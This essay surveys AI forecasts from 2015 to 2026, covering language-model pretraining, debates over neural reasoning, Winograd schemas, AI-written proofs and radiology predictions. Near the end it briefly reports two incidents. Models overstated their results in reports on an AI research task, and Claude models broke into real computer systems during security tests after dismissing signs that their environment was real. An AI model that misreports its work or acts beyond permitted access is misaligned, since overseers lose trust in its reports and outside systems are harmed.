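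Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pretrained recurrent networks either to predict the next word or, as autoencoders, to encode a whole document as a list of numbers and then reproduce it. They used the resulting weights as the starting point for supervised training. A network without pretraining misjudged whether an IMDB film review was positive 13.5% of the time. Pretraining as an autoencoder lowered this to 7.24%, slightly better than the previous record.

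Next-word prediction did a little worse than the autoencoder on this test, with an error that Dai and Le give as 7.64% in one place and 8.98% in another. They suggested that predicting the next word was a short-term objective, so the network learned only enough to predict the next few words. This was a reasonable guess about the networks of 2015, but the objective itself did not have this limit. Even in their own results, next-word prediction did slightly better than the autoencoder at sorting emails by topic (15.3% errors against 15.6%).

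Dai and Le also showed that more unlabelled text helped. On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, pretraining on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews reduced the autoencoder's error from 20.3% to 16.7%. An earlier team had reached about 15% by adding labels for 215,000 phrases, so unlabelled text could replace much of that labelling. The experiment used the autoencoder, so it did not show how much the language model would have gained.

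In April 2017, Sutskever returned to the problem in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), written with two colleagues at OpenAI. One of them, Radford, had used an adversarial network to generate the bedroom images on LeCun's slides. The three suspected that earlier unsupervised methods had done badly on text because the networks were too small and the training text was too different from the text used in the tests. They trained a recurrent network for a month on 38 billion bytes of Amazon reviews, only to predict the next byte. Then they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its internal values.

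The classifier was right about 91.8% of the sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled film-review sentences, compared with 90.2% for a combination of 30 models. With a few hundred labelled examples, it outperformed every earlier system. Most of the information about sentiment turned out to be in one of the network's 4,096 units, whose value was high for praise and low for complaints. That unit alone was enough to classify 92.3% of IMDB reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 raised this only to 92.9%. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit's value.

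The network had learned to track sentiment without being told what it was, apparently because angry and happy reviewers use different words. This was striking evidence that predicting text could teach a network something more abstract than spelling. But Radford and colleagues also reported a "capacity ceiling". On Yelp reviews of businesses, using 10,000 times as many labelled examples improved accuracy by only a little over one percentage point, and a simple count of words and phrases did slightly better than the network. The network was also poor at judging whether two sentences about everyday scenes had similar meanings. A sceptic in 2017 could reasonably have seen it as just a clever way to classify product reviews.

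GPT removed much of that doubt in June 2018. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, used a transformer instead of a recurrent network and books instead of reviews. Pretraining adjusted the weights to maximise

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where uᵢ is a token and the model sees up to k tokens before it. The researchers chose books because they contain long continuous passages, and the transformer could use the earlier parts of a passage better than a recurrent network could. They then rewrote each task as a single piece of text. For a multiple-choice question, for example, they joined the passage, the question and one possible answer, and trained the model to give the right combination the highest score.

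GPT's largest gain was on a test of common sense in which the model chooses the right ending for a short story from two options. It scored 86.5%, against 77.6% for the best earlier system. It was weaker on a task with only 2,490 labelled examples, deciding whether one sentence implies another, where it scored 56% and an older system scored 61.7%. Radford and colleagues trained GPT to predict the next word, but they wrote that it was unclear which objective worked best, since researchers had tried several and each had worked best on different tasks.

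Four months later, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) changed the training objective. GPT predicts each word only from those before it, but a reader often needs the words that follow as well. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens at random and trained a transformer to predict them from the text on both sides. They usually replaced a selected token with a special marker, but 10% of the time they substituted a random token, and another 10% of the time they left the original in place. This kept the model from depending on the marker, which never appears in real tasks.

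BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with GPT's 72.8. On the small dataset where GPT had failed, the larger version of BERT reached 70.1%. Devlin and colleagues also trained a version the same size as GPT, which averaged 79.6 on eight of the tests, compared with GPT's 75.1. BERT had also trained on about four times as much text, so reading in both directions did not account for all of this gain. Adapting the finished model to a new task took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, so a small group could use it without repeating the expensive initial training.

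### Why text was easy to overlook

LeCun's 2016 slides contained a good formulation of unsupervised learning, although he wrote in them that nobody knew how to formulate it. Under the heading of word embeddings, he described a network that would "predict a word from previous words and/or following words". GPT does this with previous words and BERT with words on both sides. In 2001, Bengio and colleagues had already published a neural network that predicted the next word.

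The *Nature* review also treats language models separately from unsupervised learning. LeCun and colleagues devote several paragraphs to language models and explain that a network trained to predict the next word learns similar representations for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". But when they predict the rise of unsupervised learning, they cite eight works on methods such as Boltzmann machines, autoencoders and models of natural images, and none on language models.

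This was partly because researchers already used language models as parts of other systems. In speech recognition, the models helped choose between transcriptions that sounded alike, and in translation they helped make the output fluent. Researchers most often used unlabelled text to learn word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. They then put these vectors into a network and trained the rest of it on labelled data. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) went further by using two language models, one for each language, to set the starting weights of a translation system.

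Text also looked like a poor source of information by the measure in LeCun's cake analogy. A video frame contains millions of bits, while a token from BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 carries at most log₂(30,000), or about 15 bits, hardly more than an ImageNet label. But nobody has to label the text by hand, which matters more than the number of bits per token. Hiding 15% of the 3.3 billion words in BERT's training text gives up to 7 billion bits in one pass, about 600 times as many as all the labels in the ImageNet contest.

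Counting bits also treats them all as equally useful. Most of a video frame repeats the frame before it, and much of the rest is detail that no one could predict or would want to, such as the exact movement of leaves. People leave most of this out when they write. A sentence about a glass falling off a table records that the glass broke, but not where every fragment landed.

The comparison with animals gave researchers another reason not to start with text. Babies and cats learn that objects fall without reading about it, so it seemed natural to start with what they see. The recurrent networks of the time were also bad at using long texts. LeCun wrote in 2016 that they "cannot remember things for very long", and proposed adding a separate memory. Until the transformer arrived in 2017, a researcher who tried next-word prediction would have got results like those of Dai and Le, which were good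 but gave no reason to expect GPT-3.

### How well the forecasts did

The general prediction was correct. Learning without labels became the main stage of training for the most capable systems and, as LeCun had said it would, supplied the information for networks with billions of parameters. In the 2016 abstract *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, LeCun argued that giving very large systems a kind of common sense would require training them on natural data that nobody had annotated. This forecast was good, and more specific than most in these years. His definition of unsupervised learning, predicting any part of the input from any other part, also describes BERT well.

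LeCun did pay some attention to text. In 2014 he recommended prediction-based methods for sequences to people entering the field. The abstract for his talk at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2016, in Robohub's *Yann LeCun* (2016), gives "video or text" as examples of the raw data from which machines should learn. NIPS's *Predictive Learning*, the abstract for his keynote the following month, lists images, videos and text. His mistake was to give text too little emphasis, and emphasis is most of what makes a research forecast useful. Someone who followed his advice in 2016 would probably have worked on adversarial networks or video.

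Adversarial networks later produced convincing pictures, but they did not become the general method of pretraining, and video prediction did not become the main source of common sense. On a 2016 slide, LeCun illustrated common sense with the sentence "Gérard picks up his bag and leaves the room". A person can infer that Gérard stood up, walked to the door and took the bag with him. LeCun expected machines to make such inferences after learning a predictive model of the world. Two years later, GPT, which was trained on novels, made its largest improvement on a test of very similar inferences.

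The *Nature* review made a more specific but less accurate prediction about vision. LeCun and colleagues expected much of the progress to come from networks that used reinforcement learning to decide where in an image to look. Mainstream vision research did not develop that way.

The timing is harder to judge because hardly anyone gave a date. The review's phrase "in the longer term" probably meant more than the three years that passed before GPT. LeCun's estimate of the "next several years", in his 2016 abstracts, was about right for text but too early for video.

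By 2019, after the success of language models, LeCun had begun calling the bulk of the cake "self-supervised" learning. In slides from that October, a year after BERT, LeCun (2019) still illustrated this kind of learning with the prediction of future video frames. Two years later, The Next Web (2021) reported that he, Bengio and Hinton had highlighted the transformer as one of the field's recent advances.

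LeCun's cake analogy was less accurate about reinforcement learning, which it compared to the cherry. Companies now use reinforcement learning heavily to train language models in step-by-step reasoning, so it contributes far more than the analogy implied. However, these models have already learned from enormous amounts of text, which is consistent with LeCun's view that rewards alone provide too little information.

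### LeCun's case against relying on text

LeCun still thinks machines need to learn from something like video. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, which are networks that predict how a situation will change and what effect an action will have.

In talks in 2025, LeCun supported this with another estimate of how much information a learner receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. The text used to train one of the largest language models comes to roughly the same amount, and a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read it. LeCun concluded that training on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence.

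He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent probability e of making the answer irretrievably wrong, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)^n. With e = 1%, this is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

His alternative predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of a video instead of its pixels, so it can leave out unpredictable details. In June 2025 his group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained this way on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories it had not seen. This is progress on the problem that produced blurry frames in 2016, although picking up and placing objects is far from general common sense.

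The later achievements of language models are the best reply to LeCun. A formal proof fails if a single step is wrong, so his formula implies that long proofs should be almost impossible for them. Yet AI systems solved the whole Putnam exam in 2025 with computer-checked proofs and settled open research questions in 2026. The formula fails because it wrongly assumes that a model cannot detect a mistake, go back and try something else. LeCun could fairly answer that these systems also used reinforcement learning and proof-checking software, so they do not show that predicting text is sufficient. But those additions made language models much better at reasoning without first giving them a child's experience of the physical world.

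Like the cake analogy, the comparison with a child's eyes is weak because it counts raw bytes. People who are blind from birth develop common sense without visual data. LeCun's own method works by discarding most of the detail in a video, which suggests the useful information is much less than 10^14 bytes. Leading models train on images as well as text, so "text alone" no longer describes the systems he is criticising.

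His argument is stronger for physical skills and for how little practice people need to learn. Language models learned to write essays and prove theorems well before robots could fold laundry as fast as shop staff, and the models needed far more text than any person could read. A system that learned from video as efficiently as a child might do better at both, but nobody has built one.

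## Expectations for language and reasoning

A network can learn a lot from unlabelled text without being able to reason about it. In 2015 deep learning had transformed speech and image recognition but had done much less for language, and researchers disagreed about what was missing. Some thought networks needed built-in symbols or rules, while others expected them to learn to reason once they had a memory they could write to. François Chollet, an engineer at Google, thought existing kinds of network would never reason, however much data they had. By 2026 neural networks were proving famous conjectures, largely because they had learned to write out long chains of reasoning in text, which none of these proposals had included.

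### Language in 2015

The leaders of deep learning had picked language as their next target. LeCun said in June 2015 that the next big step was for machines to understand whole sentences and paragraphs. At a workshop that summer, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence compared natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to a rabbit in the headlights, "waiting to be flattened". Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor, collected these remarks in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015) and told his colleagues not to panic. He was adapting his presidential address to the Association for Computational Linguistics, so many of his readers worked in the field Lawrence had described.

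The results supported his view. In speech and vision, deep learning had suddenly cut error rates by a quarter or a half. The gains in language were smaller, and most came from word vectors rather than from networks with many layers. Manning thought this could easily remain true, because dramatic gains might be possible only with raw signals such as sound. He also quoted the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, who doubted that feeding huge amounts of data to "black-box learning architectures" was the way to handle language. Manning found that argument much less convincing, and the success of large language models has since proved him right.

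Manning's expectations about the role of people were less accurate. He thought linguists would keep designing language systems, and gave the example of Universal Dependencies, a project to mark grammatical relations the same way in every language. Large language models learned to translate, summarise and answer questions without any such scheme. Manning also wanted networks that could work out the meaning of a new sentence from the meanings of its parts. Networks did learn to do something like this, but from enormous amounts of text rather than from a linguist's design.

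### Networks with a memory

Recurrent networks were bad at remembering the details of long inputs. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave a network a separate memory, somewhat like a computer's. According to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), the memory is a table with N rows of M numbers each, and a neural network called the controller reads from and writes to those rows.

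An ordinary computer reads exactly one row at a time. Training by gradients can't cope with this, because a small change in a weight would either make no difference or make the controller jump to another row. The Neural Turing Machine instead reads a weighted average of all the rows:

r = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_N m_N

Here mᵢ is the content of row i, and the weights wᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. If one row holds 10 with weight 0.9 and another holds 20 with weight 0.1, the controller reads 11. Shifting weight to the first row moves the result smoothly towards 10, so backpropagation can train the controller to weight the right rows.

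Graves and colleagues trained the system only on inputs and correct outputs, and it learned to copy sequences, sort them and recall items from a list. *Survey of reasoning using Neural networks* (2017) describes a copying test in which the network trained on sequences of length 20 and then had to copy sequences of length 100. A standard recurrent network handled longer inputs poorly, which suggests that the network with a memory had learned something closer to a procedure.

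In a Reddit question session in November 2014, summarised in KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*, Hinton said the machine's sorting had made him believe for the first time that deep learning would do "real reasoning in the not too distant future". He added that he would be disappointed if in five years nothing could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened.

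Researchers at Facebook developed a related design, the memory network, which stored sentences as separate entries and picked out the ones relevant to a question. They also wrote bAbI, a set of tests that each check a single skill. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) compares these to the tests that programmers run on software. In one task the system reads "John is in the playground" and "John picked up the football", and has to combine the two sentences to answer "Where is the football?" LeCun and colleagues mentioned both kinds of memory in their 2015 review, and hoped that operations on large vectors would replace rules for manipulating symbols.

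Others at Facebook were less hopeful. In *Computers Still Have a Long Way to Go on Visual Reasoning*, Larry Zitnick, who led a research group there, told an audience in 2016 that computers could not answer a similar question: Mary goes into the hallway, John moves to the bathroom, Mary travels to the kitchen; where is Mary? He was exaggerating, since memory networks already answered many such questions, though they had trained on thousands of nearly identical, program-generated ones. No system could read an ordinary children's story and answer questions about it.

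Zitnick also said that "more data is not the solution". He had seen image-captioning systems describe common scenes very well and unusual ones absurdly, and he concluded that reasoning was a separate problem from recognition. Because he saw no clear way to solve it, he declined to predict when anyone would. He was wise not to give a date, but more data turned out to be a large part of the solution.

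### The case for built-in structure

Psychologists were among the best-informed critics of deep learning, because they had studied how little experience people need to learn. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argued that people learn quickly by building models of what causes what. Infants already know that objects are solid and continue to exist, and that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game can infer that the character is seeking rewards and avoiding harm, and so can tell which objects are good and which are bad. A network that starts without this knowledge has to learn it by trial and error.

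Lake and colleagues thought future neural networks might well have intuitive physics and psychology, either built in by engineers or learned from earlier tasks, so they were not forecasting that neural networks would fail. They also wrote that their article had little bearing on AI that made no attempt to imitate people. But their sharp distinction between predicting and building models has aged badly. OpenAI's sentiment neuron showed in 2017 that a network can learn to represent something about the world simply because doing so helps it predict text.

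Gary Marcus of New York University wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that deep learning systems had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences" and would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling". *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) repeated most of these concerns, added others and suggested that the method might be "approaching a wall".

His main argument rested on a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to output whatever number they received. The numbers were in binary, with one unit for each digit, and the training examples were all even. The networks correctly reproduced new even numbers but failed on odd ones, typically giving 14 for 15.

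A network trained to copy even numbers in binary turned 15 (1111) into 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the output unit for the last digit never had to switch on during training. A person would notice the rule "copy the input", which holds for any number, but the network had learned what to do with each digit separately. Marcus thought that most of deep learning's weaknesses arose because networks could fill in the gaps between their training examples but could not go beyond them. He attributed this to their lack of variables like the x in algebra.

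In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 systems that answered questions about a passage of text. When they added an irrelevant sentence to each passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. In a passage about the quarterback John Elway, a made-up sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in a different game misled one system, which had evidently been matching words without following the passage.

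Marcus proposed a hybrid in which deep learning would handle perception and symbolic programs would handle inference and abstraction. He thought everyday questions such as "Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt?" needed different tools, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had even tried to answer them with deep learning. Five months later, GPT made its largest gain on a test of everyday inferences about short stories.

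By 2017 some of the optimists had doubts as well. Marcus quotes Hinton as telling the news site Axios that year that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, and Axios reported that he thought the field would probably have to invent entirely new methods. Google researchers had published the transformer, which is trained by backpropagation, a few months earlier.

### Chollet's limit

Chollet, who had created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, posted two essays on its blog in May 2017. In *The limitations of deep learning* he described a trained network as a chain of smooth transformations that turn one list of numbers into another. Such a chain works if the training examples densely cover the kinds of input it will receive. He called this local generalisation, and contrasted it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can handle situations unlike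 any they have met. He argued that a network would need thousands or even millions of practice launches to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

François Chollet wrote that no amount of data would enable deep learning models to program, make long-term plans or apply the scientific method. He was sure that a network trained on millions of descriptions of software products, along with the code engineers had written for each, still could not read a new description and write the code.

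Chollet supported this by pointing out that even learning to sort a list was "tremendously difficult" for a neural network. Sorting is an exercise for beginners in programming, so a network that could barely manage it in 2017 was plainly a poor reasoner. Hinton had looked at the same task and become an optimist, because as far as he knew, no network had learned to sort from examples a few years earlier, and he was paying attention to how fast networks were improving.

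In the second essay, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet predicted that networks would gain parts from ordinary programming, such as loops, lists and "if" statements, and combine these with learned pattern recognition. He expected this to be "far more tractable and useful than directly generating source code".

### A test of common sense

These arguments were hard to settle because nobody agreed on what would count as reasoning. The Winograd schema challenge was a serious attempt at a test. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 and named it after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the original example. The example pairs the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" with a version in which "advocated" replaces "feared".

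In the first sentence "they" means the councilmen, and in the second it means the demonstrators. The grammar is identical, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of why a council might refuse a permit. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by counting which words occur together. A sentence about a racing car that overtakes a school bus because "it" is going so fast would be excluded, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear near each other. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a simple rule such as always picking the nearest noun gets about half right.

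In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recall that in 2011 it still seemed reasonable to think that any machine able to resolve the ambiguous pronouns in Winograd schemas would have to use common sense. The schemas took skill to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 273.

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in New York in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000. Its first round consisted of 60 pronoun problems, mostly from books. Some had more than two possible answers, so guessing would get 44% right on average. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 people tried the candidate problems and gave the intended answers 91% of the time.

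Six programs entered the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, and none came near the 90% needed for the second round. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that scores ranged from 32% to 48%. After the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the files, two of the three programs from Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China rose to 58%, or 35 right answers. Random guessing would get about 26 right, give or take 4. The best result was therefore only slightly better than luck would explain, even without allowing for its being the best of six.

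Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, told IEEE Spectrum in *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that he did not think anybody would pass the next contest, planned for 2018. He said a program that won convincingly would have shown "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge". The 2018 contest never took place, but researchers kept using the sentences, and Kocijan and colleagues list the scores.

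| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Best contest entry | 58% on 60 pronoun problems |
| 2018 | Systems built on BERT | No better than always giving the commonest answer, on a related test called WNLI |
| May 2019 | Kocijan's team | 72.5% on the 273 standard sentences |
| June 2019 | Liu's team | 89.0% on WNLI |
| November 2019 | Sakaguchi's team | 90.1% on the 273 standard sentences |

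All the successful systems of 2019 were transformers that had first learned to predict words in large amounts of text. Researchers then trained them further on similar pronoun problems.

### What would not happen in two years

The Winograd challenge also led to one of the period's few specific short-term forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, describes it in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). At a conference, a panel of famous AI researchers had mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident could *not* be done in the next two years.

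After a silence, one panellist suggested a robot that could put away dishes without breaking them. Another was "quite confident" that scores on Winograd schemas, then between 50% and 60%, would not reach 80% or 90%, whatever techniques people used.

The second forecast was narrowly right. Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that the panellist's forecast had about a year left to run, and the first score near 90% came in June 2019. The panellist would have been wrong if he had said three years instead of two.

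Yudkowsky thought the silence showed that the panel's confidence about distant dates did not come from any model of how the field would develop. If researchers could tell what was impossible in the next ten years, they should have been able to easily name things that were impossible in two. That is a good argument, but the panelists may have stayed silent for other reasons. A two-year forecast could have embarrassed them, and Yudkowsky mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and might have set his company to work on whatever they named. Yudkowsky's is also the only account here, and he was arguing for a conclusion. Still, the 2016 survey supports his view, since its respondents gave dates 77 years apart for two versions of nearly the same question.

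### Did the test measure common sense?

Several researchers had warned from the start that programs might pass the Winograd test without understanding anything. Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, told Davis in a 2011 email that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques". The language researcher Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. In 2019, a system by Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5%.

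Paul Trichelair and colleagues later found that a program could solve 37 of the 273 sentences by simple association. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program could choose the roof because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that the scoring was lax and that language models might have seen the sentences, which had been online for years, in training. When the researchers corrected for such problems, scores fell significantly.

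These faults cannot account for the whole result. A program that got all 37 easy sentences right and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57%, far below 90%. It is harder to tell how much of the result was due to leaked answers. The models of 2019 had probably learned a good deal about trophies, suitcases and permits, but so patchily that a change in wording could lead them to a wrong answer.

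Kocijan and colleagues, who included Marcus and two of the test's designers, concluded that solving Winograd schemas is not the same as having common sense, and that common sense remained one of AI's major unsolved problems. The first conclusion still seems right. As Yudkowsky has argued more generally, the impressive tasks that machines manage first tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, so each success is partly evidence that the task was easy. The second was reasonable in 2022 but is now much too strong for written questions, because current models handle everyday questions far more varied than pronoun puzzles.

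### From attention to written reasoning

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, reads text by much the same method that the Neural Turing Machine used to read its memory. For each word, the network calculates how relevant every other word is and takes a weighted average. The weights come from

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_n))

where sᵢ is a score for how well word i matches what the network is looking for. In a sentence about a trophy that is too large for a suitcase, "trophy" might score 2 and "suitcase" 0 when the network processes the word "it". If there were no other words, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. The researchers who built networks with memories were therefore right about how to look things up. They had expected to need a separate table, but in the transformer the text itself serves as the memory.

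A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work before it produces each word. It may get 17 × 24 wrong if it has to answer immediately. But if it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, it can read both results back and add them to get 408. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples in the prompt to get their largest model to write out such steps. Its score on a set of school word problems rose from 18% to 57%, with no change to its weights.

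From 2024 companies trained models to do this well, starting with OpenAI's o1. The method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a simple version, training then changes the weights in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of the log-probability of the attempt

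If two of the model's eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Measured against that average, the right attempts count as +0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones count as −0.25 and become less likely. The model can learn habits such as checking a step or starting again without being shown how to reason, because these habits lead to right answers more often. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that such training had raised one model's score on a hard school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%.

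Chollet had foreseen part of this. He wrote that models would need loops and storage. A model that writes out its reasoning has both, because it runs once for every new word and can read what it has written. He also expected backpropagation alone to be insufficient, since gradients can't pass through the discrete steps of a program, and listed reinforcement learning among the possible remedies. But he thought engineers would have to add loops and storage as programming components, whereas models gained these abilities while producing ordinary text.

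Generating source code directly, which he considered the less promising approach, became one of the most successful uses of AI, and models can now often do a day's programming work. Companies later did something close to the experiment he had imagined with product descriptions and code, and it worked.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test of these forecasts, because a proof of an open conjecture can't be copied from the training data. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean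 community certified it the day after its release.

Others followed within two weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which algebraic calculations are inherently slow. Then, in a five-page paper, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

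Marcus had argued that networks fail when they have to go beyond their training examples. A defender of his view could call these proofs interpolation between examples in some very large space, since they combine known techniques, but human mathematicians combine known techniques too. If interpolation can produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, being restricted to it is no longer much of a limitation.

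Marcus also wrote that deep learning had no way to learn an abstraction from a verbal explanation, a claim that has dated. He made up the word "schmister", for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, to show how easily people learn this way. In 2020 Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and found that it could use them properly in sentences. However, the model had needed an enormous amount of text to acquire this ability, and the milestones that limited how much practice a machine could have were among those that AI was slowest to reach.

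Hinton's optimism looks more accurate, though he expected progress too soon. Ten years passed between his remark about real reasoning and the first models trained specifically to reason. He had hoped that by November 2019 a system could watch a video and tell its story, but none could do this reliably for an arbitrary video. In June 2024 he said that AI's reasoning had already passed the level many experts had expected for 2025, according to Pique Newsmagazine's *AI systems may make mistakes now but are quickly getting smarter* (2024). He was right that networks could learn to reason, but the machine that had convinced him did not become a common design.

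### Symbols outside the network

Lean is a symbolic system in Marcus's sense. It applies fixed rules, written by people, to discrete symbols, and it never accepts a step just because the step looks plausible. The most celebrated proof of 2026 came with 17 million lines of Lean code, which counts against the claim that the proofs of that year show symbols are unnecessary.

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus cited AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for geometry problems, as support for combining neural and symbolic methods. In AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a program with hand-written rules works out what follows from them. This is close to the hybrid he had recommended in 2018, since the rule-based program does most of the deduction.

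In the newer work, the network chooses the strategy, invents the intermediate results and writes the steps, and Lean only checks them. Marcus was right that AI would benefit from symbolic tools, but wrong to expect that symbolic programs would do the inference while networks handled perception. In 2026 networks do the inference too. The case for building symbols into the network itself looks even weaker, because networks learned to write Lean in much the same way as they learned to write English.

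### Are the answers reliable?

The critics' warnings about reliability have held up better than their forecasts of what networks could not do. A model that often fails can still solve hard problems if something reliable discards the failures. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, and a proof checker will identify it. Without a checker, the model gives its user a wrong answer nine times out of ten. Marcus and Chollet saw systems that often failed and inferred that they could not reason, but frequent failure does not establish that.

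Models have also become much more accurate without outside help. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got the right final answer to 49. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first because the human solutions contained mistakes. A sceptic in 2018 would probably not have expected this from a system that learned by predicting text.

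Models do worse on open-ended tasks when nobody can check the answer quickly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Newer models did better, but the method was not new to them.

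Unfamiliar situations still cause trouble for AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This failure is more sophisticated than mistaking Jeff Dean for John Elway, but Marcus's advice not to trust such systems fully outside familiar conditions still applies.

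Chollet has kept most of his list of limitations. *The future of AI*, a chapter in a later edition of his textbook, still has sections on models' difficulty with novelty, sensitivity to phrasing and trouble learning programs that generalise. One heading reads "Scale isn't all you need", which is defensible, since reasoning models needed reinforcement learning as well as scale. But it is a much weaker claim than his 2017 one, that no amount of data would enable deep learning models to program.

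## Forecasts that came too early: driving, radiology and robots

While Chollet and Marcus underestimated neural networks, other insiders were too optimistic. Between 2014 and 2016, these insiders predicted that AI would soon read medical scans better than doctors, make driving licences unnecessary and tell the story of what happens in a video. Some of this has happened, though years late. The delays had several causes, only some of which concern how well networks learn.

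### What the forecasters said

Hinton made the best-known of these predictions in late 2016, when he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." According to *Is the Singularity Near?*, a page on a teaching website about MRI scans, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years because it would get much more experience. He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

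According to the podcast Data Skeptic, Hinton made this remark at a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Bengio was on stage and nobody objected. In June 2026 Hinton remembered the occasion as just a lecture at a hospital. He may have been thinking of an earlier talk, because he mentioned at the conference that he had said the same thing at a hospital.

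Hinton's ten-year forecast ran out in late 2026, and the United States has more radiologists than when he made it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an economist's estimate that their number grew by about 10% in a decade. The American College of Radiology says it rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that training programmes offered a record 1,478 places in March 2026, although fewer people applied.

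Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, was more careful. In his March 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, he said it was hard to predict when the technology would be ready. But he added that his elder son, who was 11, could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and said, "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen." This was more a goal than a forecast, and its deadline was the autumn of 2019.

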